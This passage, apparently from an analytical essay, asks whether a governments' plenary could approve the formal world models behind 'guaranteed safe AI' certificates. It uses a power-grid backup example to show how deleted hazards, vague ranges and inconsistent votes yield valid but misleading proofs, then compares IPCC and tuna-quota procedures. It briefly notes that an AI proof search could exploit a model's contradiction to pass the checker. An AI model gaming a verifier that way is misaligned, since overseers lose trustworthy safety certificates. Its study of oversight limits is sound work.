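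A valid proof could describe a different machine from the one installed. Cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, but governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, which inspectors should check rather than a plenary.

### What a checker cannot tell

Even in mathematics, people can get the formal statement wrong. Xena gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The formal version looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader would spot this mistake quickly, but longer statements are harder to check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For a recent formal proof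 of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeds, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. World models lack this protection. A mistake in one can make the proof easier, and the proof would still pass every check. If the model leaves out the technician who can move cables, the software has one less threat to withstand. If two of the model's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, including the safety of the data centre.

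The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A safety proof also depends on the whole world model, and only observation can show whether that model is right. Engineers can test the meters, inspect the wiring, and compare the model's predictions with what happens. Ammann's thesis accepts a similar limit for scientific models, including those of climate and epidemics, and suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

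### A 10,000-line model at the pace of an IPCC plenary

People would therefore have to examine the model itself, which might take a plenary roughly 730 hours. This estimate assumes that the model has 10,000 lines, about as many as the code behind the Hodge statement, that each line is equivalent to eight words, and that delegates work at the pace of IPCC-58, about 110 words an hour.

10,000 lines × 8 words ÷ 110 words per hour ≈ 730 hours

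This comes to about 91 eight-hour days, or eight sessions as long as IPCC-58. The plenary would need four sessions at five words to a line and 140 words an hour, or about fourteen at twelve words to a line and 90 words an hour. Under the first estimate's assumptions, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take about 140 years of round-the-clock work.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many lines of a formal model are routine, and delegates would approve them without discussion. But changing one definition affects every line that uses it, so the plenary might have to reopen lines it had already agreed. Few diplomats can read formal languages, and many countries send only one delegate. The data centre would also change its equipment during the approval process, so parts of the approved model would be out of date before the last session.

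Adopting the model page by page would be far quicker than approving it line by line. At 50 lines to a page, the model would fill 200 pages. Delegates at IPCC-58 got through the longer report at nine pages an hour, and at that rate they would finish the model in about 22 hours. They could go that fast only by leaving the content to the experts.

### Can any model be accurate enough?

Even with unlimited time, a plenary would need an adequate model to approve, and some critics doubt that there could be one. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even if they had, nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run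 as designed but not that it would land. Hatfield-Dodds complains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposed use in biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

People and societies are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and say such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Hazards are also hard to list completely. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that a program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To prove that the program causes no harm anywhere, its designers would first have to describe every way the rest of the world can fail.

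Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, it doesn't need to predict an exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way. The model would list everything a person might do, without assigning a probability to each action, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

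Such cautious bounds can reject some useful systems, or even all of them. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could help it enter. This would be much easier than simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Ammann also limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on the choices of individuals whose behaviour doesn't average out. While the system runs, a monitor would compare events with the model and switch to a safer backup if they diverged. One commenter on Ammann's reply objected that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary, but the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor can reveal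 that it isn't. Another commenter on the reply asked how anyone could put a reliable bound on human psychology. Ammann largely concedes that point by excluding problems that depend on individual choices.

The reply is much more convincing for machines that engineers design to be verified. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because designers can choose ones that are easy to verify. In the data centre, they could seal the racks and fit a sensor that cuts the power when anyone opens one. The model would then no longer have to predict the actions of a technician, who may be acting on a government's orders. It would have to be right about the seal and the sensor instead, and foreign inspectors could test both with simple tools.

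The objection therefore holds for a model of society as a whole, but not for a model of a sealed data centre. Governments could plausibly certify the data centre model, though it covers only a small part of what worries people about AI. A certificate would show that no customer had exceeded the cap, but not how customers below the cap were using their share.

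## What negotiation does to a formal model

Delegations at a plenary would ask for changes even to a model of something as limited as a sealed data centre. An IPCC summary can remain accurate after many such changes. When governments removed the emissions figures for income groups in 2014, the remaining sentences were still true because each had its own support in the chapters. A proof, however, depends on all its premises together, so changing one line can reverse the result for the whole system.

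### Two backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues hope guaranteed safe AI could help secure infrastructure such as power grids. In an invented example, a state lets an AI system run its power grid. A live grid can't be left without control, so two conventional controllers stand ready to take over if the AI system goes wrong. Neighbouring states draw power from the same grid and want proof that these backups are good enough. The states have agreed on a specification that the chance of both backups failing in the same year may be at most 0.001.

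Each controller fails with probability *p* = 0.02 per year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, well within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication to show how redundancy can support a strong guarantee, and they state that the failures must be independent. Two controllers that run the same software in the same building don't meet that condition, since one flood or one bug can stop both.

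Engineers often describe this problem with a single number, the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) reports that it is still the default method in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. The risk of losing both controllers then has two parts. A common cause stops both with probability β*p*. Each controller also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)*p*, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1 − β)*p*)².

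risk = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If β is 0.05, this gives:

0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)² = 0.001 + 0.000361 ≈ 0.00136

The system fails because common causes alone use up the whole allowance of 0.001, so a third or even a tenth backup of the same type would not help. The state would have to make the two controllers less alike, or make each more reliable, with *p* below about 0.0156. The formula is crude, since it counts two failures months apart as a double failure, but it is detailed enough to show what delegates can do to a model.

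### One line deleted

Suppose the plenary goes through this model line by line, and one delegation, from the state that owns the grid, objects to the line on common causes. It can argue, as delegations have at the IPCC, that the evidence is thin, that the line singles out one type of equipment, and that the subject belongs in another document. The other delegations want to finish, so they agree to delete the line. The formula shrinks to *p*², the computed risk falls to 0.0004, and the system passes.

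The proof is valid, and every checking program will accept it. In the approved model, both backups fail together about once in 2,500 years. If β is really 0.05, the figure is about once in 735 years, and the certificate is false. The deletion violates the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and to overstate those effects where that is feasible. But a verifier takes the model as given, so it can't detect the violation. The deletion gives readers a mathematical proof that they are safe, while a similar one in an IPCC summary would only leave them uninformed about common causes.

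The state could have obtained a pass honestly by persuading the others to raise the limit from 0.001 to 0.0015, which governments have the authority to do. The certificate would then have given a weaker but true guarantee. Deleting the hazard is more tempting because no minister has to defend a higher risk at home.

### Bargaining over β

Delegations that can't agree on a β of 0.05 might instead approve a line stating that β lies between 0 and 0.1. Diplomatic texts often contain compromises like this, which each side can read as supporting its own view. But a proof that covers the whole range has to hold in the worst case, where β is 0.1 and the risk is 0.00232. Nobody can certify the system at that risk, even though the plenary has agreed on the text.

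| What the plenary approves | Calculated yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 0.00136 | Fails |
| No line on common causes | 0.0004 | Passes |
| β between 0 and 0.1 | Up to 0.00232 | No certificate |
| β = 0.03 | 0.00098 | Passes |

Delegates could instead treat every value in the range for β as equally likely and use the average risk. The average is again 0.00136, so the system still fails. If they cut the top of the range from 0.1 to 0.06, the average falls to 0.00098 and the system passes. Delegates would then argue about where the range ends instead of about the value of β.

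Vagueness therefore has a different effect in a world model than in an IPCC report. The approved statement that the Kyoto Protocol "offers lessons" gave governments a text they could all accept, but it lost its content. A vague premise in a world model favours whoever wants no certificate, and a delegation can insist on vague wording while appearing modest about the evidence.

The system passes only if β is below about 0.031, and any delegation can work this out in a minute. Delegates therefore know which number to fight for, whereas an IPCC delegate can only guess how a phrase will affect later negotiations. Lagos and Ávila report that typical beta factors for well-designed redundant equipment run from about 1 to 10 per cent. They treat 5 per cent as realistic, and 20 per cent as a case in which the components are poorly separated. The critical value of about 3.1 per cent is well inside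 the typical range, so engineering practice won't settle the matter, and a delegation could argue for a value on either side that an engineer wouldn't find absurd.

More data would help only slowly. Engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how many of those failures it shares with others, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out. If 500 such pairs of controllers were in service worldwide, they would take about five years to produce 100 failures. Roughly three of these would have a common cause if β were 0.03, and five if it were 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

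Engineers therefore fill the gap with judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plant control systems, describes two methods that derive β from qualitative features of the equipment. Reliability engineers decide how much each feature counts, then one method adds the resulting scores and the other multiplies them. A delegation reluctant to demand a value of 0.03 outright could instead request different weights or the other method, and present the request as a technical comment.

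Rivalry between states protects a model only from changes that harm somebody in the room who understands them. The owner of the grid wants β below 0.031, and its neighbours, who would suffer in a blackout, want the true value or something higher. But if most of the states in the room use the same controllers, those states all gain from a low figure and may approve it without argument.

### Hazards, assumptions and requirements

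In ordinary logic, removing a premise never allows anyone to prove more. Deleting the line on common causes made a new proof possible because it also strengthened another premise. A list of hazards normally comes with the unwritten premise that nothing else can go wrong, so striking a hazard off the list means assuming that it can't happen.

Two edits that look almost the same can therefore have opposite effects. If delegates delete common causes from the formula, they set β to 0 and the system passes. If they delete only the line "β = 0.05", β can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, every failure has a common cause and the risk is 0.02, twenty times the limit.

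Some lines restrict what the model allows. The figure of 0.02 for each controller might come from tests in cooled rooms. If so, the model must assume that the control rooms stay below 30 degrees. A delegation whose own control rooms are hot could have that assumption deleted as unrealistic. The proof would then have to cover rooms at any temperature. No useful figure for *p* holds at every temperature, so nobody could prove that the system is safe, even for a state whose control rooms are cool.

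Deleting a requirement from the specification, by contrast, narrows what the certificate covers. Suppose the specification also requires that hospitals get their power back within two hours of a double failure. Without that clause, the proof about the backups remains true, but the certificate no longer covers how quickly hospitals regain power. Anyone who reads the specification can see that this is no longer covered.

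| Deleted line | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | Common causes of failure | Can become possible but misleading |
| A restrictive assumption | Control rooms stay below 30 degrees | Can become impossible |
| A requirement | Hospitals regain power within two hours | Stays true but proves less |

A delegation that wants a weak system certified will dispute the hazards listed in the model, and one that wants to block a good system will dispute the model's assumptions. Neither has to change the specification, which is the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

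Deleting a hazard from the world model can also make a requirement ineffective without changing its text. Suppose delegates word the hospital clause to apply only after a failure with a common cause. If they then delete common causes from the model, no such failure can happen in it, and the system satisfies the clause even if the hospitals never get their power back. Specialists call this *vacuity*. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that a property can pass because the condition that would trigger it never arises, and that commercial model checkers (programs that compare a design with formal requirements) now routinely look for such cases. Vacuous passes are common even when everyone wants the right answer. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that about 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design,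 and that these passes always point to a real problem.

Diplomats would probably produce more of these vacuous requirements, because they like to add conditions. At the IPCC, the phrase "depends on national circumstances" weakens a sentence about emission markets. In a specification, it would have to become a formal condition, such as "if national circumstances permit, hospitals regain power within two hours". A state that judges its own circumstances could declare that they never permit this, and so satisfy the requirement by doing nothing. A vacuity check would catch this condition and the emptied hospital clause, but it would miss the original deletion, because the model still contains failures and the limit of 0.001 still restricts something.

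### When majorities contradict each other

A plenary might try to avoid these deletions by voting on each disputed line, but this can create a worse problem, which philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. In its standard form, a group votes on *p*, on "if *p* then *q*", and on *q*. The philosopher Christian List illustrates it in *Paradoxes* with a panel of experts who vote on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some level, whether that level would bring two degrees of warming, and whether the warming will happen.

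In the grid example, *p* already stands for a probability, so let S be the statement that the two backups share software, and let C be the statement that common causes contribute to the risk. Three delegations vote as follows:

| | S | If S, then C | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegation 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Delegation 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

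Each delegation's views are consistent. Delegation 2 thinks the shared software is too well tested to matter, and delegation 3 thinks the software differs. But different majorities accept S, accept that S implies C, and reject C.

A committee can work with an inconsistent record for years before anyone asks for an explanation, but an inconsistency undermines a formal model immediately. An inconsistent specification "can prove any property", as *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) puts it. The grid's owner could use such a model to prove that its backups never fail, and a hostile neighbour could use the same model to prove that they always do.

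List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this fault affects a whole class of procedures, not only simple majority voting. Any procedure that accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition alike will sometimes produce collective judgments that are incomplete, contradict each other or leave out something that follows from them.

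One option is to give some propositions priority by settling them first. If the chair holds votes on S and then on "if S, then C", both pass. C follows without a vote, so common causes go into the model, and with β at 0.05 the system fails. If the chair starts with C, the majority rejects it. The majority then accepts S, and the plenary has to reject "if S, then C" to stay consistent. Common causes stay out of the model and the system passes. The same three delegations, with the same opinions, reach opposite results depending on the order the chair chooses.

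Delegations can also misstate their views. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) describes a judge who opposes a verdict and changes it by pretending to doubt one of the facts behind it. Delegation 2 could do the same. It believes that the backups share software, but if it votes against S, the majority for S disappears and C no longer follows. The misstatement would be hard to prove in a plenary of governments, and it would look like ordinary scientific caution.

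### Why consensus tends to leave gaps

The IPCC doesn't vote on its text, so an IPCC-style plenary would seldom record three contradictory majorities. If one delegation's objection were enough to remove a line, none of the three lines on shared software would survive. Delegation 3 would block S, delegation 2 would block "if S, then C", and both would block C. List and Pettit point out that a unanimity rule keeps a group consistent by leaving its judgments incomplete. They think most groups that adopted it would get nothing done.

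When the IPCC reaches such a deadlock, it leaves the sentence out. In the grid model, that would mean omitting the line on common causes, which would leave an unwritten premise that nothing else can go wrong. The calculated risk would be 0.0004, and the system would pass. Consensus would have avoided the contradiction by deleting a hazard, without anyone having to ask for the deletion, and this can make the proof misleading.

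*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that causal models are especially vulnerable to this when experts combine their views of what causes what. If experts accept every link that a majority supports, the links can form a loop, which the kind of causal model studied in the paper does not allow. In one example, poor crop yields cause famine, famine causes political conflict, and conflict causes poor yields, although no single expert believes in the whole loop. Accepting only the links that all the experts support prevents loops but may leave the model sparse or even empty.

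Negotiation can also leave out a connection that every delegation accepts. Suppose three delegations all believe that a heatwave can knock out both backups. One thinks it would overload the cooling, another that it would damage the power supply, and the third that it would keep the repair crews at home. Each route has one supporter and two opponents. If the plenary approves the model link by link, it rejects all three routes, and the finished model shows no connection between heat and failure. Bradley and colleagues describe the same pattern with abstract variables and offer no general solution.

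Requiring a majority large enough to rule out loops in every case can come close to requiring consensus. The majority for each link has to exceed (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of variables in the model. With three variables, that is more than two thirds. With 100 variables, it is more than 99 per cent, or at least 194 of 195 governments, so a single country could not block a link but two could. Engineers could avoid loops more easily by first agreeing on the order in which events occur, because no cause can come after its effect. Majority decisions on the links could then not create loops, but the heatwave would still be missing.

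### Approved passages that conflict

Unanimous approval rules out contradictions only if delegations believe the lines they approve. If every delegation believed every line, the model could contain a contradiction only if each delegation's own beliefs did. But when silence counts as agreement, delegates can let lines pass that they don't believe, or concede one point to win another. Separate contact groups may also settle related passages in ways that conflict.

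Suppose engineers have now fully separated the two controllers, and every delegation accepts that their failures are independent. The delegations still disagree about reliability. One camp puts the yearly chance of failure at 0.01 for each controller and the other puts it at 0.03. The first camp therefore calculates a chance of 0.0001 that both fail, and the second camp calculates 0.0009. One contact group negotiates the figure for the first controller, another the figure for the second, and a third the figure for a double failure. All three split the difference:

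| Passage | First camp | Second camp | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller fails | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Second controller fails | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Both fail | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

The plenary approves the three numbers and the statement that the failures are independent. Each passage looks reasonable, but if the failures are independent, the chance of losing both must be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the approved figure is 0.0005. Bradley and colleagues show that averaging normally produces this inconsistency. If two experts agree that two events are independent but disagree on the probabilities of both events, an equal average of their probabilities does not preserve the independence.

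A careful reader of an IPCC summary might notice the discrepancy and an author would correct it, but in a formal model the same discrepancy makes any statement provable. The model implies that 0.0004 = 0.0005. Subtracting 0.0004 from both sides gives 0 = 0.0001, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by the risk of a blackout, whatever its value, shows that the risk is zero. Each step is valid, so a checking program would accept the proof.

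A computer could find this conflict at once because it involves only three numbers and a multiplication. Other conflicts may be buried in definitions that thousands of lines depend on. No program can detect every inconsistency, and the tools that *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* examined did not check for them. The safeguard was that nobody can build software to an inconsistent specification, so programmers would eventually run into the problem. A world model lacks this safeguard because it describes a grid that already exists, and nobody has to build anything from it. An AI system searching for a proof might well be the first to find the contradiction, and a proof based on it would pass the checker.

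### What formal text exposes

Much of this danger can be countered because a formal model is precise enough for everyone to see at once when an edit changes what a proof shows. When the delegation asks to delete common causes of failure, someone can rerun the calculation while it is still speaking and show the risk falling from 0.00136 to 0.0004 and the result changing from fail to pass. The delegation would then have to explain to its neighbours why common causes don't belong in a model of backup controllers.

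In the grid model, the harm from each edit can be measured, and small states could see the figure on screen without an expert delegation of their own. With diplomatic prose, nobody could calculate how much content the passage on the Kyoto Protocol lost in 2014, and participants and scholars still argue about how much harm such changes do.

In a related argument about democratic oversight, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state all the assumptions behind their claim that a system is safe enough, and that regulators and the public can challenge those assumptions. They also suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. If a plenary used this method, delegates could see, before accepting an amendment, a specific blackout that the old text ruled out and the new one allows.

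The screen would have to show the risk as well as whether the system passes. Suppose one delegation gets *p* lowered from 0.02 to 0.017, and another later gets β lowered from 0.05 to 0.04. Either change alone leaves the system failing, but together they lower the risk to 0.00095 and the system passes. Delegates who saw only "fail" after the first change would think it harmless and attribute the pass entirely to the second.

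Showing the calculation also reveals the critical value to every delegation. But hiding the results until the text is final would probably do more harm than good, because large delegations would run the calculation privately and only the small ones would have to guess.

Recalculation can't establish which version is right. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 changes the result in the same way whether delegates did it because of better evidence or in exchange for an unrelated concession. Recalculation does show delegates where to demand reasons, and that may often be enough for explicit deletions and contradictory numbers, because dishonest ones are hard to defend once their effect is visible.

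The advantage disappears when there is no edit to trigger a recalculation. Before the Copenhagen session in 2014, IPCC authors left out material that governments had already rejected in Berlin. Engineers who expected a dispute over common causes could likewise leave them out of the first draft. The screen would then show a risk of 0.0004 throughout the negotiation without any delegation having changed a line.

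## Cases in which governments adopted technical methods and simulation models

Governments have endorsed technical methods that determine what emissions a country must report or how many fish and whales it may catch, though no plenary has yet examined a formal world model. Governments negotiated what a method should cover, how much risk to accept and what to count, but seldom changed the models or equations. In one case they accepted a method and never used it.

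### The greenhouse gas inventory guidelines

For the IPCC's Methodology Reports on counting emissions, governments negotiate the outline and scientists write the chapters under an IPCC task force. The Panel adopts only the overview chapter and accepts the technical chapters as a whole. According to the IPCC procedures, the "large volume and technical detail" of those chapters limits how much governments can change in a session. The cover must describe the report as accepted "but not approved in detail", and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. They may later change the chapters to match the overview chapter, as they would for an SPM. Since the overview mainly describes the report's background and structure, disputes over its wording are unlikely to change the equations in the technical chapters.

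Once accepted, the guidelines become mandatory only if the parties to a treaty separately decide to require them. In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement required every country to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. They made the IPCC's 2019 refinement of those guidelines optional. A government can therefore accept a method at the IPCC and argue later, in another forum, about whether it is binding.

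For most sources of emissions the guidelines offer three *tiers* of method. Tier 1 multiplies a simple count by a default factor from the guidelines. Suppose a country has a million dairy cows and the default is 100 kilograms of methane per cow per year:

1,000,000 cows × 100 kg = 100,000 tonnes of methane

Countries multiply their methane emissions by 28 to get the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a similar warming effect over a century, so this country reports 2.8 million tonnes. Tier 2 replaces the default with a national factor, based here on the cows' weight, feed and milk yield. If that factor is 90 kilograms, the total falls to 2.52 million tonnes, even though the cows are the same. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements, such as a simulation of the herd's digestion through the seasons.

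The guidelines make it harder for a government to pick whichever tier gives the lowest total. Countries are expected to use Tier 2 or 3 for the sources that matter most to their totals. They also have to recalculate earlier years when they change method, so that a new factor doesn't look like a cut in emissions, and international reviewers can question their evidence. Governments have more choice over definitions. For example, a country counts the carbon that its managed land absorbs, and it decides for itself which of its forests are managed.

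The recent dispute over carbon removal was about scope. Governments had asked the IPCC for a methodology report on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere or capture it for storage, but in Hangzhou in February 2025 they could not agree on the outline. They disagreed mainly over a proposed volume on removing carbon dioxide from bodies of water, which would have covered methods such as adding alkaline minerals to the sea so that it absorbs more of the gas. Critics consider these methods immature and fear they could harm marine life. The Panel had to return to the outline in Lima that October.

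An agreed method for counting such removals could let a country subtract them from its reported emissions, so the table of contents had financial consequences. Governments were disputing it before the authors had written any equations.

### How scientists test a catch rule

Fisheries commissions have gone further than the IPCC by adopting rules that scientists tested on simulation models. In the traditional system, scientists estimate the size of a fish stock and governments then negotiate how much to catch. Governments manage Atlantic tuna fishing through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT). When it changed its system for bluefin tuna, ICCAT (2022) acknowledged that it had often struggled to set catch limits under the traditional system, and that poor data had made it hard for its scientists to give robust advice.

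The alternative is *management strategy evaluation*. Scientists build several *operating models*, each a simulated fish stock with its own assumptions about, for example, how many young fish survive or how far adults travel. Governments state their objectives as probabilities. A computer applies a proposed catch rule to each simulated stock. The rule uses imperfect survey data like those available in real life, never the true number of simulated fish. It sets a catch, the stock grows or shrinks, the computer generates new survey data, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. Governments choose a rule after seeing how the candidates performed across the models.

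The operating model serves as the world model here, and the objectives resemble a safety specification. But simulations only sample possible futures, whereas a proof covers every future the model allows. The results also depend on the weight given to each model. Suppose a rule leaves the stock healthy in 80 per cent of one model's runs, 65 per cent of another's and 40 per cent of the most pessimistic model's. If the three count equally, the average is about 62 per cent, and the rule meets a target of 60. If the pessimistic model counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the average is about 56 per cent, and the rule fails. If the rule had to meet the target in every model, it would fail whatever the weights.

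### The bluefin tuna procedure of 2022

In November 2022, ICCAT adopted a tested rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna. Governments make the decision to adopt, and ICCAT's recommendations bind members that don't formally object. The rule covers two stocks that mix at sea, a large eastern one that includes the Mediterranean and a much smaller western one.

Scientists tested the candidates on 48 operating models, with 48 simulations of each, or 2,304 simulated futures running to 2052. The recommendation does not specify how much weight each model carries in the results. The only weights it lists are for the surveys and catch records that the rule uses as inputs. It does set out the governments' objectives:

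| Objective | What governments chose |
|---|---|
| Stock status | At least a 60% chance that each stock is neither overfished nor being overfished |
| Safety | At most a 15% chance that either stock falls below 40% of the spawning stock needed for the maximum sustainable yield |
| Yield | The highest overall catch in both areas |
| Stability | A limit may rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 35% every three years |

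A 60 per cent chance of a healthy stock is not very ambitious, but everyone can see how much risk the governments accepted. The safety objective applies only from the eleventh year of the simulations, because some of the models start with depleted stocks that need time to recover. That is reasonable when comparing rules, but the objective therefore does not cover the years up to 2032.

The chosen rule, called BR, is simple enough to work out on paper. For each area, it combines five indices of abundance into a weighted average, smooths that average over three years and sets the catch limit in proportion to the result. Below a threshold of 1, the limit falls with the square of the average, so an average of 0.5 allows a quarter of the catch allowed at 1. The rule then dampens the change by taking the square root of the ratio between the new limit and the old one. A calculated rise of 44 per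 cent becomes a rise of 20 per cent, because the square root of 1.44 is 1.2.

Governments set the objectives and chose the rule after their bluefin panel (Panel 2) met four times that year. Scientists built the models, ran the tests and now run the rule every three years. The commission "shall then adopt" the resulting limits unless the scientists identify *exceptional circumstances*, such as a stock in a state outside the range considered plausible in the tests.

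Governments' wishes affected the formula. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), in *BR CMP as at end August 2022*, tuned it to specifications from Panel 2's July meeting. They report that the dampening step reduced the typical variation in catch limits by about 25 per cent while barely worsening the other results. The final version also triples the weight of three of the five western indices, all from fishing fleets, with the stated aim of avoiding a steep drop in western catches during the 2030s. Their combined share of the total weight rose from just over half to more than three quarters, while the share of the larval survey, the only western index that doesn't depend on fishing, fell from about 23 to 11 per cent.

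A preference for steady catches thus changed weights that would otherwise have reflected how reliable each index was. This is much less dangerous than deleting common causes from the model of a power grid, because it changed the rule but left the simulated fish the same. Scientists could test the altered rule on the same 48 models and see how it affected the stocks.

### How governments used the rule

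The rule set annual limits of 40,570 tonnes in the east and 2,726 in the west for 2023 to 2025. Scientists then obtained a new genetic estimate of the western stock by looking for close relatives among sampled fish. The rarer such relatives are, the larger the adult population must be. At a meeting in Sète in April 2025, ICCAT's scientists considered the estimate important evidence on the key uncertainty in the models (ICCAT, 2025).

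With this estimate included, the models put the western stock in 2016 at about the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield, up from about 70 per cent of that level, according to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*. The new figures were within the range that scientists had already tested, but the larger stock sizes had become more probable. The scientists could not agree on whether this amounted to exceptional circumstances. They may have disagreed purely about the evidence, but ICCAT's members send their own scientists to the committee, and the answer was worth almost 400 tonnes of tuna a year to the western fleets. The committee offered governments the result of the adopted rule alongside that of a retuned version:

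| Annual limit, in tonnes | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| Adopted rule, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| Retuned rule, 2026–2028 | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Limit that governments set, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

Governments chose the higher of the two figures for the east and exceeded both in the west. Recommendation 25-05, in which ICCAT (2025) set the western limit, notes that catches of up to 120 per cent of the rule's output do not count as exceptional circumstances. Governments used this tolerance for total catches as the limit itself, setting it at exactly 120 per cent of the rule's output of 2,568 tonnes. The adopted rule called for a cut of about 6 per cent, but governments agreed on a rise of 13 per cent. In its press release, ICCAT (2025) described the rise as "based on the current management procedure".

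The genetic evidence partly excuses the governments, since the western limit is only 4 per cent above what the retuned rule would have allowed. But that rule would also have cut the eastern limit by 3,212 tonnes, which they did not accept. They agreed to set the limits for 2029 to 2031 strictly according to the procedure, though they may revise the procedure first.

#### The catch that the United States stopped counting

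In January 2026 the United States told ICCAT that it would report its recreational catch of western bluefin but no longer count it towards its quota, because the western rules did not explicitly require it to do so. The letter cited a recommendation that ICCAT had already replaced. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) includes the replies. Canada pointed out that the simulations had assumed that every fish killed would count, and warned that the management procedure "would no longer be valid". The European Union recalled that it had been uncomfortable stretching the scientific advice by 20 per cent, and said that any excess would trigger the protocol for exceptional circumstances. Japan said the US recreational catch in 2024 was 451 tonnes.

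If every country filled its quota and the United States caught another 451 tonnes, the total western catch would reach about 3,533 tonnes, or 138 per cent of what the adopted rule allowed. The United States could take the extra catch without altering the models or the rule, by changing what counted towards its quota. In 2022 the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, had described US leadership as instrumental in adopting the procedure.

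ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026) records that the panel discussed the letter in March. The chair of ICCAT's scientific committee, Craig Brown, confirmed that the recommended limit was based on catches that included US recreational fishing. The United States replied that it was still considering changes to its domestic rules. The panel asked the scientists to assess the effects of both the 20 per cent increase and the uncounted catch.

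#### Reopening the models

At the same meeting, Brown told governments that the models needed revision. New data clearly suggested that some of the original assumptions had little evidence behind them, and the western stock had very probably never been as depleted as scientists had assumed. Several governments thought it premature to discuss changes. They had adopted the procedure partly for its stability, and they worried that frequent revisions would make it too technical for them to take ownership of their decisions. Others considered such a revision standard practice.

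The United States argued that the western stock had recovered substantially and that the procedure kept an unfair starting point by tying future limits to past ones. It wanted the scientists to estimate sustainable catches afresh. Several governments refused to support this, saying it would pre-empt the scientists' review. The panel did agree that scientists should use the latest data on how the two stocks mix. It also asked them to consider genetic evidence and explain it better, after the EU had said that governments not involved in the genetic studies might be unable to judge their strengths and weaknesses.

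It had become hard to separate improving the model of the fish from winning a larger quota for whoever proposed the change. The panel's chair, Shingo Ota of Japan, acknowledged this when discussing North Atlantic albacore, another tuna. He explained that governments spend a long time debating whether to require a 60, 65 or 70 per cent chance of a healthy stock, with the effect on the catch limit in mind.

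ICCAT's experience suggests that governments follow a rule more readily when it raises catches. Its albacore rule has produced three increases in a row, and governments accepted the full 19 per cent rise for eastern bluefin, but they overrode the rule for western bluefin, which called for a cut. Decisions at the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission fit the same pattern. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new harvest strategy*, reports that the commission adopted a strategy for the recovering Pacific bluefin in September after ten years of research and mediation. The strategy allows slightly larger catches now and reduces them automatically if the stock declines. At the same meeting, members failed to agree on a framework for three other tunas, which would have restricted fishing if any of them declined. These are only a few cases, and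 both commissions may yet enforce a cut.

### A whaling algorithm that governments accepted and never used

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) pioneered the use of simulations to test rules. In 1982 its members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and called for a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks. The IWC's Scientific Committee then developed a new method for calculating catch limits. Scientists proposed five algorithms and tested them over simulated centuries in which surveys were biased, catch records were badly wrong or the environment deteriorated.

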